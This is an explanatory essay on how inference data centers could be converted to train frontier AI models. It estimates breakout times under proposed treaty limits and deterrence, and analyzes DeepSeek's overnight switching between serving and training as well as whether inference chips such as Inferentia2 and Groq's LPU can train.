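# Converting inference data centers into clusters that can train frontier AI models

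## What training and serving a model each require of a data center

AI data centers do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what the model does, until it predicts text or solves tasks well. Inference, or serving, runs the finished model to answer requests without changing its weights. A developer typically trains a large model for months on one cluster, a set of chips connected to work on a single job. It then serves the model from many places at once, often on the same type of chip.

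An operator could in principle switch a data center from serving to training, since both can use the same chips. But a frontier training run (one about as large as the largest of its time) also needs fast links among the chips, memory for data that serving never creates, and months of nearly uninterrupted operation. Whether the conversion takes days or months depends on how much of this the data center can already support.

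### Why states care about the difference

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a deterrence proposal for advanced AI. It argues that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain a decisive advantage, and that states can already disrupt each other's projects through covert operations that degrade training runs or, at the extreme, physical damage to data centers. The threat of sabotage would then deter states from seeking such an advantage. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

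Deterrence of this sort needs a red line. According to *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, the proposal does not define one precisely, and Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. That example is a problem for anyone who wants to allow inference, because those AI researchers would consist largely of models being served. A frontier training run is a more convenient red line because it uses many thousands of chips for a long time, and a state can forbid it without forbidding chatbots.

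Some draft treaties treat training and serving differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would let people keep using existing models but ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros; a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point). Monitoring under this draft therefore starts with determining whether chips are serving old models or training new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals; those with hard limits on training set them between 1e24 and 1e27 FLOP.

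Under deterrence or a treaty, the other side wants warning, which is usually measured by breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that the term commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran's breakout time at a year or more. A year was chosen because it should leave enough time to organize an international response, according to Jon Wolfsthal, who served on Barack Obama's National Security Council. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

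*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) applies the concept of breakout time to AI, defining it as the time an actor would need to do something prohibited. Under this definition, deterrence is stable only if rivals can detect and respond to the attempt in less than the breakout time. When an actor converts inference capacity, breakout time runs from the decision to go beyond tolerated activity until the new model exists, so it includes both preparing the cluster and training the model.

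Breakout time measures how long a country would need to produce the material for a nuclear weapon. People often confuse it with the time to build the weapon, which is longer, and the Arms Control Association stresses that it measures capacity, not intent. It also depends heavily on existing stocks. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort of reaching weapons grade, so a country that holds such material has little enrichment left to do. The owner of an operating inference fleet is arguably in a similar position, having already bought the chips, put up the buildings and secured the electricity.

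The one-year estimate for Iran assumed that it would use its declared facilities, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the US government long thought covert ones more likely. Converting known commercial data centers is comparable to using declared facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten worry more about chips that nobody has found. They consider known data centers more manageable for a treaty because inspectors who already monitor a building can, as a last resort, have its power cut. That is reasonable where inspectors are in the building. Under deterrence alone, no outsider controls the power, and a rival has only the duration of the conversion and the training run in which to respond.

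### One step of training

Most of the arithmetic in the classic kind of training run goes into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The run consists of a very large number of identical steps:

1. The software draws a batch of text and deals it out among groups of chips, each of which holds a full copy of the model. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of up to 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*
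2. Each group runs its share of the text through the model's layers and compares the predicted tokens with the real ones. This forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per weight and token, one multiplication and one addition.
3. The chips then work backward through the layers and calculate, for every weight, how a small change would have altered the error. The result is the gradient, the list of corrections to the weights. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass.
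4. The groups average their gradients, so that every copy of the model receives the same corrections.
5. A procedure known as the optimizer, usually Adam or a relative of it, changes the weights. Adam does not apply the raw gradient; it keeps running averages for every weight from earlier steps, the optimizer state, and uses them to set the size of each change.

In synchronous training, the usual method, no chip begins the next step until all of them have finished this one.

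Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token. For example, if a model has a trillion weights and uses all of them on every token, a training step on a batch of 63 million tokens takes about 3.8e20 FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as the common unit for AI computing power, can do about 1e15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s does useful work at 40 percent of its peak speed, each step takes about nine and a half seconds. A run of 5e26 FLOP would need about 1.3 million of these steps.

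In a training cluster of 100,000 chips, one stuck chip can hold up all the others. If each chip failed only once in five years, the cluster would have a failure about every 26 minutes. Operators therefore keep spare machines, write software that restarts training quickly, and save the weights and optimizer state at intervals (some 12 TB each time for this model). A site that has only ever served models may have none of this in place, even if its chips are well suited to training.

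### One request to a finished model

Serving begins when a user's request reaches the data center and a scheduler sends it to one group of chips that holds a copy of the model. The chips first process the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill. They store intermediate results for each token in a cache of past tokens to avoid recalculating them. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, adding each token to the cache, which is called decoding.

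Prefill keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, much as training does, but decoding does not, because the chips must read all the active weights from memory for every new token and do little arithmetic with them. An H100 reads its memory at a bit over 3 TB per second. If 16 of them share a model that takes up 1 TB, one pass over the weights takes about 19 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 50 tokens per second. Serving many users at once raises total output, since one pass over the weights can produce a token for each of them. The memory bottleneck is also why some firms build chips specifically for inference.

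The groups' independence from each other matters most for a conversion. A copy of the model in Virginia needs nothing from a copy in Oregon. If a chip fails, only its group's users wait briefly while the scheduler sends their requests to another group. Each group also has little traffic in and out. A group that answers a hundred users at 50 tokens per second each sends out 5,000 tokens, or around 20 kilobytes, per second.

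A modern serving site may well have a fast internal network for reasons unrelated to training. Many operators now run prefill and decoding on separate machines and must send the cache, which can reach tens of gigabytes for a long document, from one to the other. The largest models also run across dozens of chips or more.

### Dividing a model among chips

A frontier model does not fit on one chip, and one chip would need many thousands of years to train it. Engineers divide the work among many chips in four common ways, which load different parts of the network. The fastest part is the scale-up network, which links the chips within one server or rack. In an H100 server, each chip can send about 450 GB per second to the others. The scale-out network connects servers and racks within a site, typically at 50 GB per second for each H100 in a training cluster. The slowest part is the inter-site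 links, the optical fiber between separate data centers.

**Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch, as in the training step above. The groups exchange gradients once per step over the scale-out network, and also over inter-site links if they are at different sites.

**Tensor parallelism** splits the large weight matrices in each layer across chips. Each chip computes part of the layer's result, and the chips must combine their parts several times per layer before continuing, which works well only over the scale-up network.

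**Pipeline parallelism** assigns different layers to different chips. When a chip finishes its layers, it sends the intermediate results to the next chip. The scale-out network easily carries this modest traffic, but later chips sit idle while the pipeline fills, and earlier chips sit idle while it empties.

**Expert parallelism** applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many separate subnetworks ("experts"), with each token using only a few. The experts are placed on different chips, so in every such layer each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must be sent back. The scale-up network carries this traffic as long as the experts fit into one server or rack. If they don't, the traffic puts a heavy load on the scale-out network.

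A large training run generally combines several of these methods. Serving can also use tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. It can run many copies of the model side by side, which resembles data parallelism, but those copies don't exchange gradients. Gradient exchange is therefore the one large data flow that training needs and serving lacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference for verification, by capping the data rate in and out of small groups of chips.

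The network of a training cluster need not be equally fast everywhere. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on clusters of 24,576 H100s, each made up of eight pods of 3,072 chips. All the chips within a pod could send data at full speed, but the links between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for all of them to do so at once. Meta designed its software to take account of where the slow links were. A converted inference site with an uneven network may therefore still be usable for training, though someone has to adapt the software to its particular layout.

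### Memory

Training needs far more memory than serving. The memory breakdown below is the usual one for training with Adam, where the chips calculate in 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) and keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights so that rounding does not erase very small updates.

| Held in memory, per weight | Training with Adam | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Weight used in the calculation | 2 bytes | 1 to 2 bytes |
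| Gradient | 2 bytes | – |
| Exact copy of the weight | 4 bytes | – |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 bytes | – |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 bytes | – |
| **Total** | **16 bytes** | **1 to 2 bytes** |
| For a trillion weights | 16 TB | 1 to 2 TB |
| Chips with 80 GB each | 200 | 13 to 25 |

Both columns leave out some memory use. Serving requires memory for the cache. In a model with 100 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at 2 bytes per number, the cache takes about 0.4 MB per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills 41 GB, half of an H100's memory. Training requires memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. If these take too much memory, the chips can discard most of them and recalculate them later, which increases the arithmetic by up to a third.

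Needing 200 chips for training rather than 13 for serving matters little for a frontier run, because nobody would try one on only 200 chips, though it is a serious obstacle for somebody with 13. The 100,000 H100s of the example might form 100 groups of 1,000, each holding one complete copy of everything in the training column. That takes 16 GB per chip, a fifth of an H100's memory. The groups can also divide the optimizer state among themselves, since each group needs only the updated weights. Spread over the whole cluster, the exact weights and the two running averages take 120 MB per chip.

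So memory is a weak barrier for ordinary GPUs, the general-purpose AI chips that Nvidia and AMD sell. The more chips a site has, the weaker it gets. (Some inference-only chips have so little memory of their own that the arithmetic comes out differently.)

### Traffic and distance

Spreading the work over more chips solves the memory problem by making them communicate, and the gradient is the largest item. A standard way to average it is the ring all-reduce. Suppose N participants each hold a gradient of the same size. They form a ring and cut the gradient into N pieces. In each round every participant sends one piece to its neighbor, who adds its own numbers to it. After N−1 rounds each participant holds one piece that contains everybody's contribution. Another N−1 rounds carry the finished pieces around the ring. Every participant has then sent

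traffic per participant = 2 × (N−1)/N × size of the gradient.

For large N, the traffic per chip is close to twice the size of the gradient. The method is attractive because adding more chips barely increases this traffic. Epoch AI describes a version that sends data both ways around the ring at once, which halves the load on each one-way link but leaves the total traffic per chip the same.

In the running example, the gradient of a trillion weights takes up 2 TB. Each chip in a group of 1,000 holds 2 GB of it and averages that portion with the 99 corresponding chips in the other groups, so it sends just under 4 GB per step. At 50 GB per second this takes 0.08 seconds, less than 1% of a 9.5-second step.

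If the same chips are in servers bought for chat traffic, eight chips share a single port of 25 gigabits per second. Each server has to send about 32 GB per step, which takes ten seconds. If the chips wait for the exchange to finish, each step takes twice as long, and so does the run. The run is still possible, but this estimate assumes that each server gets its full 25 gigabits per second when all of them send at once, and that the other forms of parallelism leave enough bandwidth on the port. Neither is likely in a network meant for small amounts of text. The sixteen chips in the training example send roughly 300,000 times as much data per second as the sixteen that answered a hundred users.

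Distance adds a delay that more network capacity can't remove. Light in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a signal takes half a millisecond to travel 100 km and 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km. The effect of this delay depends almost entirely on how often the chips have to wait for each other. Under data parallelism, they exchange gradients once per training step. Epoch AI calculates a delay of 24 milliseconds for a 4,800 km ring, about 0.25% of the step time in the example.

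Two distant sites can share a batch far more easily than they can share a layer through tensor parallelism, which requires frequent merging of results. With 100 layers and four merges per layer (two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass), a group of chips merges results 400 times for every portion of text. If the chips were 100 km apart, the signal delay alone would add 0.2 seconds per portion. A group that processes its share of the batch in 50 portions would lose ten seconds, which is longer than the whole step took before.

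### How long the run takes

Once a cluster works, a simple formula gives the length of the run:

time = FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization).

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful training work. Epoch AI has found values from 17 to 55 percent in its database of notable models and puts GPT-4 at around 34 percent.

A commonly used figure for the size of a frontier training run is 5e26 FLOP. It follows from Epoch AI's description of a hypothetical 5e28 FLOP run as 100 times larger than the run for xAI's Grok 4, which was the largest until then by Epoch's account. The figure is a 2025 estimate from outside xAI, and the largest runs of 2026 have probably passed it. On 100,000 H100s, at 1e15 FLOP per second each and 40 percent utilization, a run of 5e26 FLOP takes 1.25e7 seconds, or about 145 days. If frontier runs were now ten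 times larger, the same cluster would need about four years, and finishing in 145 days would take a million H100s.

A weak network or unreliable machines lengthen training by lowering utilization. At 17 percent utilization, the formula's 145 days become 340, and at 55 percent they become 105. An operator in a hurry can use the formula to work out whether training would finish sooner by starting early on a poor cluster or by spending some weeks improving it first.

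The choice of red line matters even more. On the same 100,000 chips, a run of 1e24 FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, takes about seven hours, while a run of 1e27 FLOP takes 289 days. With the lower limit, practically all of the breakout time would be preparation, and the run would be over by the time anyone noticed it. The draft therefore requires monitoring of every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 1e24 FLOP.

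Adding chips shortens the run only up to a point. The steps must run in sequence, so a larger cluster helps mainly by processing a larger batch in each step. Beyond a certain batch size, called the critical batch size, additional text improves the correction very little. Epoch AI, extrapolating from work by Bergsma and colleagues, estimates that this size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. For the run in the example, that would mean batches of about 220 million tokens and about 370,000 steps. Even at one second per step, which would require well over three million H100s, the run would last more than four days. The exact figure is unreliable because it rests on a long extrapolation, but some minimum duration exists.

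The training requirements above are for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the computing power goes to generating those attempts, which is inference, so a data center built for inference needs fewer changes when reinforcement learning makes up more of a frontier training run.

### What "inference-oriented" can mean

People call a data center an inference site for at least three different reasons, and the work of converting it differs accordingly.

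An inference data center's chips may be suited only to inference. Their designers may have left out memory, fast links or number formats that training uses, and the owner cannot add them later. Barnett and Scher list it as an open research question whether such chips are practical for training at all. If they are not, the owner has to buy other chips, and breakout time depends on the supply of those chips.

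The chips may instead be ordinary GPUs in a network built for serving, with fast links inside each server and low-bandwidth links between servers. To convert the network for training, the owner needs switches, cables, optical parts and people to install them, and perhaps more power and cooling in one place. A state can also create this condition deliberately with a rule that limits the links between servers.

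The last possibility is that a data center already has the chips and network needed for training but is currently used for inference. It may even have been training models a month ago. Converting it means redirecting users or turning them away, loading the training software and data, and checking that the machines run reliably together. This requires no new equipment or cabling, so satellite images would show little sign of it.

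## DeepSeek's servers, which switch between serving and training every day

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek has a fleet of this last kind and converts part of it every night. In an early 2025 overview of its inference system, DeepSeek said that demand for its V3 and R1 models is high by day and low at night. It runs the models on all its nodes (servers with eight GPUs each) at peak hours, and uses some of the nodes for research and training at night. The GPUs are H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links inside the server to comply with US export rules.

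Over 24 hours on February 27 and 28, 2025, the two models occupied 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average. DeepSeek put the cost at $87,072 a day, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. That equals 43,536 GPU-hours, or 1,814 GPUs running around the clock, which would fill about 227 eight-GPU nodes. This matches the reported average but confirms only the arithmetic, since DeepSeek evidently calculated the cost from its own node count.

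| | Nodes | H800s |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster that trained V3 | 256 | 2,048 |
| Serving V3 and R1, average | 226.75 | 1,814 |
| Serving V3 and R1, peak | 278 | 2,224 |

The training figure comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The serving and training fleets are so close in size that they may well be the same machines. The report describes serving V3 on "the H800 cluster", and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives the size of the network used to train V3 as "just over two thousand GPUs". Neither document explicitly states that the same nodes did both jobs.

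The gap between peak and average use shows roughly how much capacity the arrangement frees. If 278 nodes are the whole fleet, an average of about 51 were not serving, which frees about 9,800 GPU-hours a day. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, so training another V3 with only this spare capacity would take about 280 days. If DeepSeek stopped serving altogether, the full fleet could do it in about 52 days.

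### Why the nodes can change jobs overnight

The GPUs that serve DeepSeek's users by day can also train models without any hardware changes, and they use much the same number formats for both jobs. Developers commonly wait until serving to compress weights to 8 bits or fewer, but DeepSeek trained V3 with most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format, and serves it the same way. One software library can therefore do the matrix arithmetic for both. According to DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025), a list of software it has released, training and serving also use the same library for sending tokens to their experts and the same storage system, which holds training data, checkpoints and the caches for serving.

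The scale-out network is also the same. Each node has eight ports for InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. There is one port per GPU, and each carries 400 gigabits, or 50 GB, per second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the same speed for DeepSeek's serving clusters. Zhao and colleagues explain that the eight ports make up for the H800's slow internal links, which carry 200 GB per second in each direction, less than half the H100's rate. The export rules thus gave DeepSeek a reason to buy a fast network between servers, which is the part an inference site is most likely to lack.

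The nodes also need a scheduler that can move machines from one job to another. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes such software, the HAI Platform, which DeepSeek built for an older training cluster of 10,000 A100 chips. It assigns tasks to machines, handles faults and restores interrupted work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a later scheduler that covers a whole GPU cluster and can interrupt any running task at any moment.

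### The steps of a switch

DeepSeek's overview gives neither the procedure nor its duration, but an evening switch has to go roughly like this:

1. The load balancer stops sending new requests to the nodes that are about to leave. They probably leave in groups, since one copy of the model spans 4 nodes for prefill and 18 for decoding. (A few months earlier a decoding group had 40 nodes, so the grouping is evidently a matter of software.)
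2. The nodes finish the requests they have. At DeepSeek's usual 20 to 22 tokens per second, an answer of 2,000 tokens takes about a minute and a half, and one of 20,000 tokens takes about 16 minutes. An operator in a hurry can pause the requests and save their caches instead, which is how *DeepSeek-V4* handles interruptions when a model generates text for reinforcement learning.
3. The serving software shuts down and frees the GPUs' memory.
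4. The scheduler assigns the nodes to a training job, ideally after a hardware test. An undetected memory error during serving may spoil an answer, but in a long training run, Zhao and colleagues warn, such errors can spread unnoticed and damage the model.
5. The GPUs load the checkpoint, the saved state of the training run. For V3 this is about 5.4 TB: 4 bytes per weight for the exact copy and 2 bytes for each of the optimizer's two running averages, which DeepSeek keeps at half the usual precision. Its storage system has reached 6.6 TiB per second on 180 nodes. At that speed the checkpoint would load in about a second, and at a hundredth of it in little more than a minute.
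6. The software connects the GPUs to each other and the job resumes from the last saved step. A step of V3's training took 20 seconds, so an interruption wastes little work if the job saved its state shortly before.

In the morning the training job saves its state and gives up the nodes, which load the finished model and start taking requests again.

A training job also has to fit the number of free nodes. V3's training software divided the model's layers into 16 stages and spread the experts of each stage over 64 GPUs, so one complete copy took 1,024 GPUs, or 128 nodes. If all the spare capacity fell into an eight-hour night, about 154 nodes would be free, enough for one copy but not two. With fewer than 128 nodes, the engineers would have to divide the model differently. Small research jobs avoid this problem, and DeepSeek may well use the nights mainly for those.

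*ModelLess* (2026) measured how fast software can move GPUs between programs, using only eight GPUs. Two programs serving different models exchanged GPUs 23 times in an hour, and the GPUs were assigned to neither program for a total of 1.6 seconds. Two bursts of requests waited about 15 seconds. Because both programs were serving, the trial did not include loading a training checkpoint or connecting thousands of chips. DeepSeek's switch presumably takes minutes rather than seconds. It can hardly take many hours, because DeepSeek switches twice a day and needs enough of the night left for useful work.

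### Serving now needs fast links between servers too

The earlier example of servers bought for chat traffic, with eight chips sharing a 25-gigabit-per-second port, depends on each copy of the model needing little from other servers. That is not true of a large mixture-of-experts model on eight-GPU servers. V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 GB at one byte each, so a copy does not fit in a server with eight H800s, which have 640 GB of memory in total.

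DeepSeek spreads V3 over far more than two servers because that is more efficient. Most layers of V3 contain 256 experts, of which each token uses eight, plus one that all tokens use. In a batch of 32 tokens, each of the 256 experts gets one token on average, so a GPU reads an expert's weights from memory to process just one token. DeepSeek therefore spreads each layer's experts over 144 GPUs and combines the requests from all of them, so that each GPU reads only a few experts and uses them for many tokens. But this expert parallelism sends heavy traffic over the links between servers.

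Zhao and colleagues calculate what this requires of the network. They assume one expert per GPU and 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, at 1 byte per number on the way out and 2 bytes on the way back:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB per second ≈ 121 microseconds.

The GPUs alternate between two such batches, sending one over the network while they compute on the other. Each layer then takes at least 242 microseconds, so the 61 layers take at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. The real speed is about a third of that, partly because long conversations add arithmetic that the estimate ignores. If each server had only one 25-gigabit port, each chip would have 1/128 of the bandwidth, and the same formula would give 1.9 seconds per token, which is too slow for a chatbot.

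The same calculation applies to other companies that serve DeepSeek's models. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, an open-source serving program, reproduced DeepSeek's serving system on 96 H100s at Atlas Cloud, a commercial provider. Each of the 12 nodes handled 52,300 input tokens or 22,300 output tokens per second. DeepSeek's own nodes averaged 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens per second, but the figures are not directly comparable because DeepSeek's input figure includes cached text and its nodes served real conversations, while SGLang's team used 2,000-token test prompts. The result suggests that DeepSeek's serving method works elsewhere, which gives commercial providers a reason to install network links that are also useful for training.

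This closes the network gap only within a group of servers. DeepSeek's decoding groups of 144 GPUs exchange no gradients with one another, so a company that only serves could build many groups of that size with little bandwidth between them. DeepSeek's A100 cluster is some evidence that such a site could still train. It had two zones of about 600 nodes each, joined by a limited number of links. An and colleagues report that jobs spanning all the nodes still ran efficiently, because the software averaged gradients in a way that required only one pair of nodes to communicate between zones. But each zone had some 4,800 GPUs, 33 times as many as one decoding group.

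Newer hardware may reopen the gap between inference and training clusters. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in one rack with links of 900 GB per second, 18 times as fast as DeepSeek's InfiniBand ports. If all of a model's experts fit into one such rack, the tokens never need to leave it, and the owner can again save money on the network between racks.

### How far the case carries

DeepSeek built its network with training in mind, so its site is closer to a training cluster that serves users by day than to a converted inference site. Zhao and colleagues take such "unified clusters" for granted and ask hardware makers for better ways to keep training traffic from slowing down users' requests. DeepSeek's case shows how short the preparation can be when the owner has paid for everything in advance.

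Whether other owners build a full network in advance depends on what it costs. Zhao and colleagues estimate about $4,400 per GPU for DeepSeek's design, which uses two layers of switches and can connect up to 16,384 GPUs. A conventional three-layer network for 65,536 GPUs costs $7,500 per GPU, or about five months' rent at $2 per GPU-hour. An owner who expects to train with the chips will probably think this is worth paying. An owner who only plans to serve models has little reason to connect more than a few hundred GPUs this well, and would have to add the rest of the network during a conversion.

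The fleet was also small. V3's training cluster was modest even for 2024. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Meta used about eight times as many GPUs for its largest Llama 3 model. At 6 FLOP per active weight per token, with 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3's pretraining took about 3.3e24 FLOP. A run of 5e26 FLOP is 150 times larger and would take all 2,224 H800s almost 21 years at V3's training speed per GPU.

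Under a strict treaty, however, even this fleet would count as large. Training V3 took about three times the limit of 1e24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. DeepSeek's full fleet could reach that limit in about 15 days, and switching the servers from serving to training would add a few hours at most.

A fleet of 100,000 chips would not necessarily switch as smoothly, even with the same kind of network. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a failure occurs about every 21 hours with 2,048 chips and about every 26 minutes with 100,000. DeepSeek never had to roll the model back to an earlier state during V3's pretraining, but an operator who has trained only on a few thousand chips at night would still have to find out whether the software and the network work reliably when all the chips run one job for months.

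If DeepSeek gave its whole fleet to training, it would also have to shut down its service. At R1's list prices, the tokens of that day in February would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek says its real revenue was much lower, since the app is free, V3 is cheaper and there are discounts at night. At list prices, 52 days without service would mean $29 million in lost revenue, five times the $5.6 million at which DeepSeek values the GPU time for training V3. A loss of that size would hardly stop a government that wanted the model, but millions of users and a rival state would notice the outage. The nightly switch gives no such warning, because the service keeps running and the nodes change jobs every day anyway.

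## Chips built for inference and how far they can train

DeepSeek can switch its servers overnight because they contain ordinary GPUs. Other companies serve models on chips that engineers designed for nothing else.

To train a large model, chips must calculate in number formats precise enough to register small changes to the weights. Together, they need enough memory to hold the training state, which takes 16 bytes per weight, and links that can carry gradients and intermediate results between them. They also need software that can run the backward pass. Chips sold for inference vary widely in which of these requirements they miss, and some meet them all.

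### Inferentia2 is a training chip with fewer links

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, designs two families of AI chips, Inferentia for serving and Trainium for training. Despite the names, the second Inferentia and the first Trainium are nearly the same chip. AWS's *Inferentia2 Architecture* and AWS's *Trainium Architecture* list two cores of the same design for each, with identical arithmetic speed and memory. (A TFLOPS is a trillion FLOP per second, and a GiB is about 1.07 GB.)

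| | Inferentia2 | Trainium, first generation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed, 16-bit | 190 TFLOPS | 190 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 32 GiB | 32 GiB |
| Memory speed | 820 GiB/s | 820 GiB/s |
| Links to other chips | 2 | 4 |
| Chips in the largest server | 12, in a ring | 16, in a grid |
| Network of that server | 100 gigabits/s | 800 or 1,600 gigabits/s |
| Network per chip | 8 gigabits/s | 50 or 100 gigabits/s |

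AWS's *Amazon EC2 Inf2 Instances for Low-Cost, High-Performance Generative AI Inference* and *Amazon EC2 Trn1/Trn1n Architecture* give the network speeds, and The Next Platform's *How AWS Can Undercut Nvidia With Homegrown AI Compute Engines* gives the link counts. In the Next Platform article, Gadi Hutt of Annapurna Labs, the AWS division that designs the chips, explained the resemblance. Generating text depends on how fast a chip reads its memory, so AWS kept the expensive memory. It saved money on links because a ring is enough to pass results along when serving, whereas training needs short paths between all the chips and a lot of network bandwidth.

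The first Inferentia, which went on sale in 2019, was much less suitable for training. According to AWS, it has 8 GB of ordinary memory, which it reads at 50 GB per second, about a seventeenth of Inferentia2's speed. AWS then wanted to serve large language models, which need the same kind of memory as training does, so improving Inferentia for serving also made it better for training.

Number formats are no obstacle either, since Inferentia2 supports both 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. AWS lists one extra feature for Trainium, stochastic rounding, which helps when the weights have only 16 bits. In the common BF16 format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a training step should raise a weight from 1 to 1.001, ordinary rounding returns it to 1 every time and the correction is lost. Stochastic rounding moves it up to 1.0078 about one time in eight, so the corrections are right on average.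 An owner of Inferentia2 chips can do without this feature by keeping the usual 32-bit copy of the weights, which takes more memory.

Software for training on Inferentia2 also exists, because it and Trainium use the same AWS toolkit, Neuron. Scher and Thiergart conclude that owners could probably use some inference chips for training without significant effort. They cite a 2023 blog post by Chaim Rand, who trained a small image-recognition model on both chips. Trainium was faster, but on the smallest servers Inferentia2 delivered about 39 percent more training per dollar. Neuron could not train every type of model at the time, and Rand warned that some models might run on Trainium but fail on Inferentia2.

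In a second test, published later in *AI Model Optimization on AWS Inferentia and Trainium*, Rand ran the full training step, including the backward pass and Adam, on a single Inferentia2 chip. The speed rose from 252 to 1,093 images per second, mostly because he switched to 16-bit numbers and sent data to the chip in larger portions. The images were random noise, so the test could not show whether a model learns properly. PyTorch's *High performance Llama 2 deployments with AWS Inferentia2 using TorchServe* says that Inferentia2 servers support training Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model. Neither source gives results for thousands of chips, where the low-bandwidth network between servers would matter.

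A rough calculation suggests that the network would slow training down without preventing it. Suppose an owner has 100,000 Inferentia2 chips, in about 8,300 servers, and wants to train the trillion-weight model from the earlier example. At 40 percent utilization, a step on 63 million tokens takes 50 seconds and a run of 5e26 FLOP takes 760 days. If 100 servers share one copy of the model, the training state fills about two fifths of their memory. Each server then has to send

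- about 40 GB of gradients per step, which takes 3.2 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, and
- about 90 GB of intermediate results, which takes 7.3 seconds. (This assumes that each server holds one of 100 layers and that the model represents each token by 30,000 numbers, about right for its size.)

Even if the chips did no arithmetic while communicating, each step would take only about a fifth longer. The network is fast enough because the chips are slow. Finishing in 145 days would require about 530,000 chips, and communication would then lengthen each 9.5-second step by almost half.

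Both results assume that all servers can send at full speed at the same time. AWS offers this for Trainium, in clusters of more than 100,000 chips, but the owner of a serving fleet has had little reason to pay for it. A mixture-of-experts model would also put much more traffic on the network, since its experts would not fit into a server with 12 chips. The owner might therefore spend some months on new switches and cables, but could keep the chips.

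### Groq's processors have very little memory

Groq, a start-up whose technology Nvidia took over in December 2025, built a chip called the LPU (language processing unit). The LPU keeps a model's weights in SRAM, a type of memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units, whereas a GPU fetches them as needed from memory stacks next to the processor. SRAM is far faster than those stacks, but it takes up so much space that little of it fits on a chip.

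In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, a rack with 256 LPUs of a newer generation. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* reports a comparison by Nvidia's Ian Buck between the LPU and Rubin, Nvidia's GPU of the same year. The LPU reads its memory at 150 TB per second, compared with 22 TB per second for Rubin, but it holds only 500 MB, compared with Rubin's 288 GB. The high bandwidth makes the LPU extremely fast at decoding, but the small memory means that even serving a large model takes many chips. A trillion weights at one byte each fill the SRAM of 2,000 LPUs, or about eight racks.

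Training the same model requires 16 TB. Groq's first chip had 230 MB of SRAM by the usual account, and More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) supports this figure by calling 500 MB "just over double the first chip". The number of chips needed to hold the training state is then:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed for 16 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Groq, first generation | 230 MB | about 70,000 |
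| Groq 3 LPU | 500 MB | 32,000 (125 racks) |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 56 (less than one rack) |

These counts don't include memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass. If the chips save only the input to each layer and recalculate the rest, a text of 8,000 tokens takes up 48 GB. A pipeline of 100 stages has about 50 such texts in progress on average, which adds 2.4 TB and requires 4,800 more of the newer LPUs.

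Keeping some of the training data structures outside SRAM lowers the barrier. Nvidia also puts 12 TB of ordinary DDR5 memory into each LPX rack. For this model, the exact weights and Adam's two running averages take up 12 TB and are used only once per step, so an owner could spread them over the DDR5 memory of many racks. SRAM would then hold only the 16-bit weights and the gradients, which take up 4 TB, or 8,000 LPUs.

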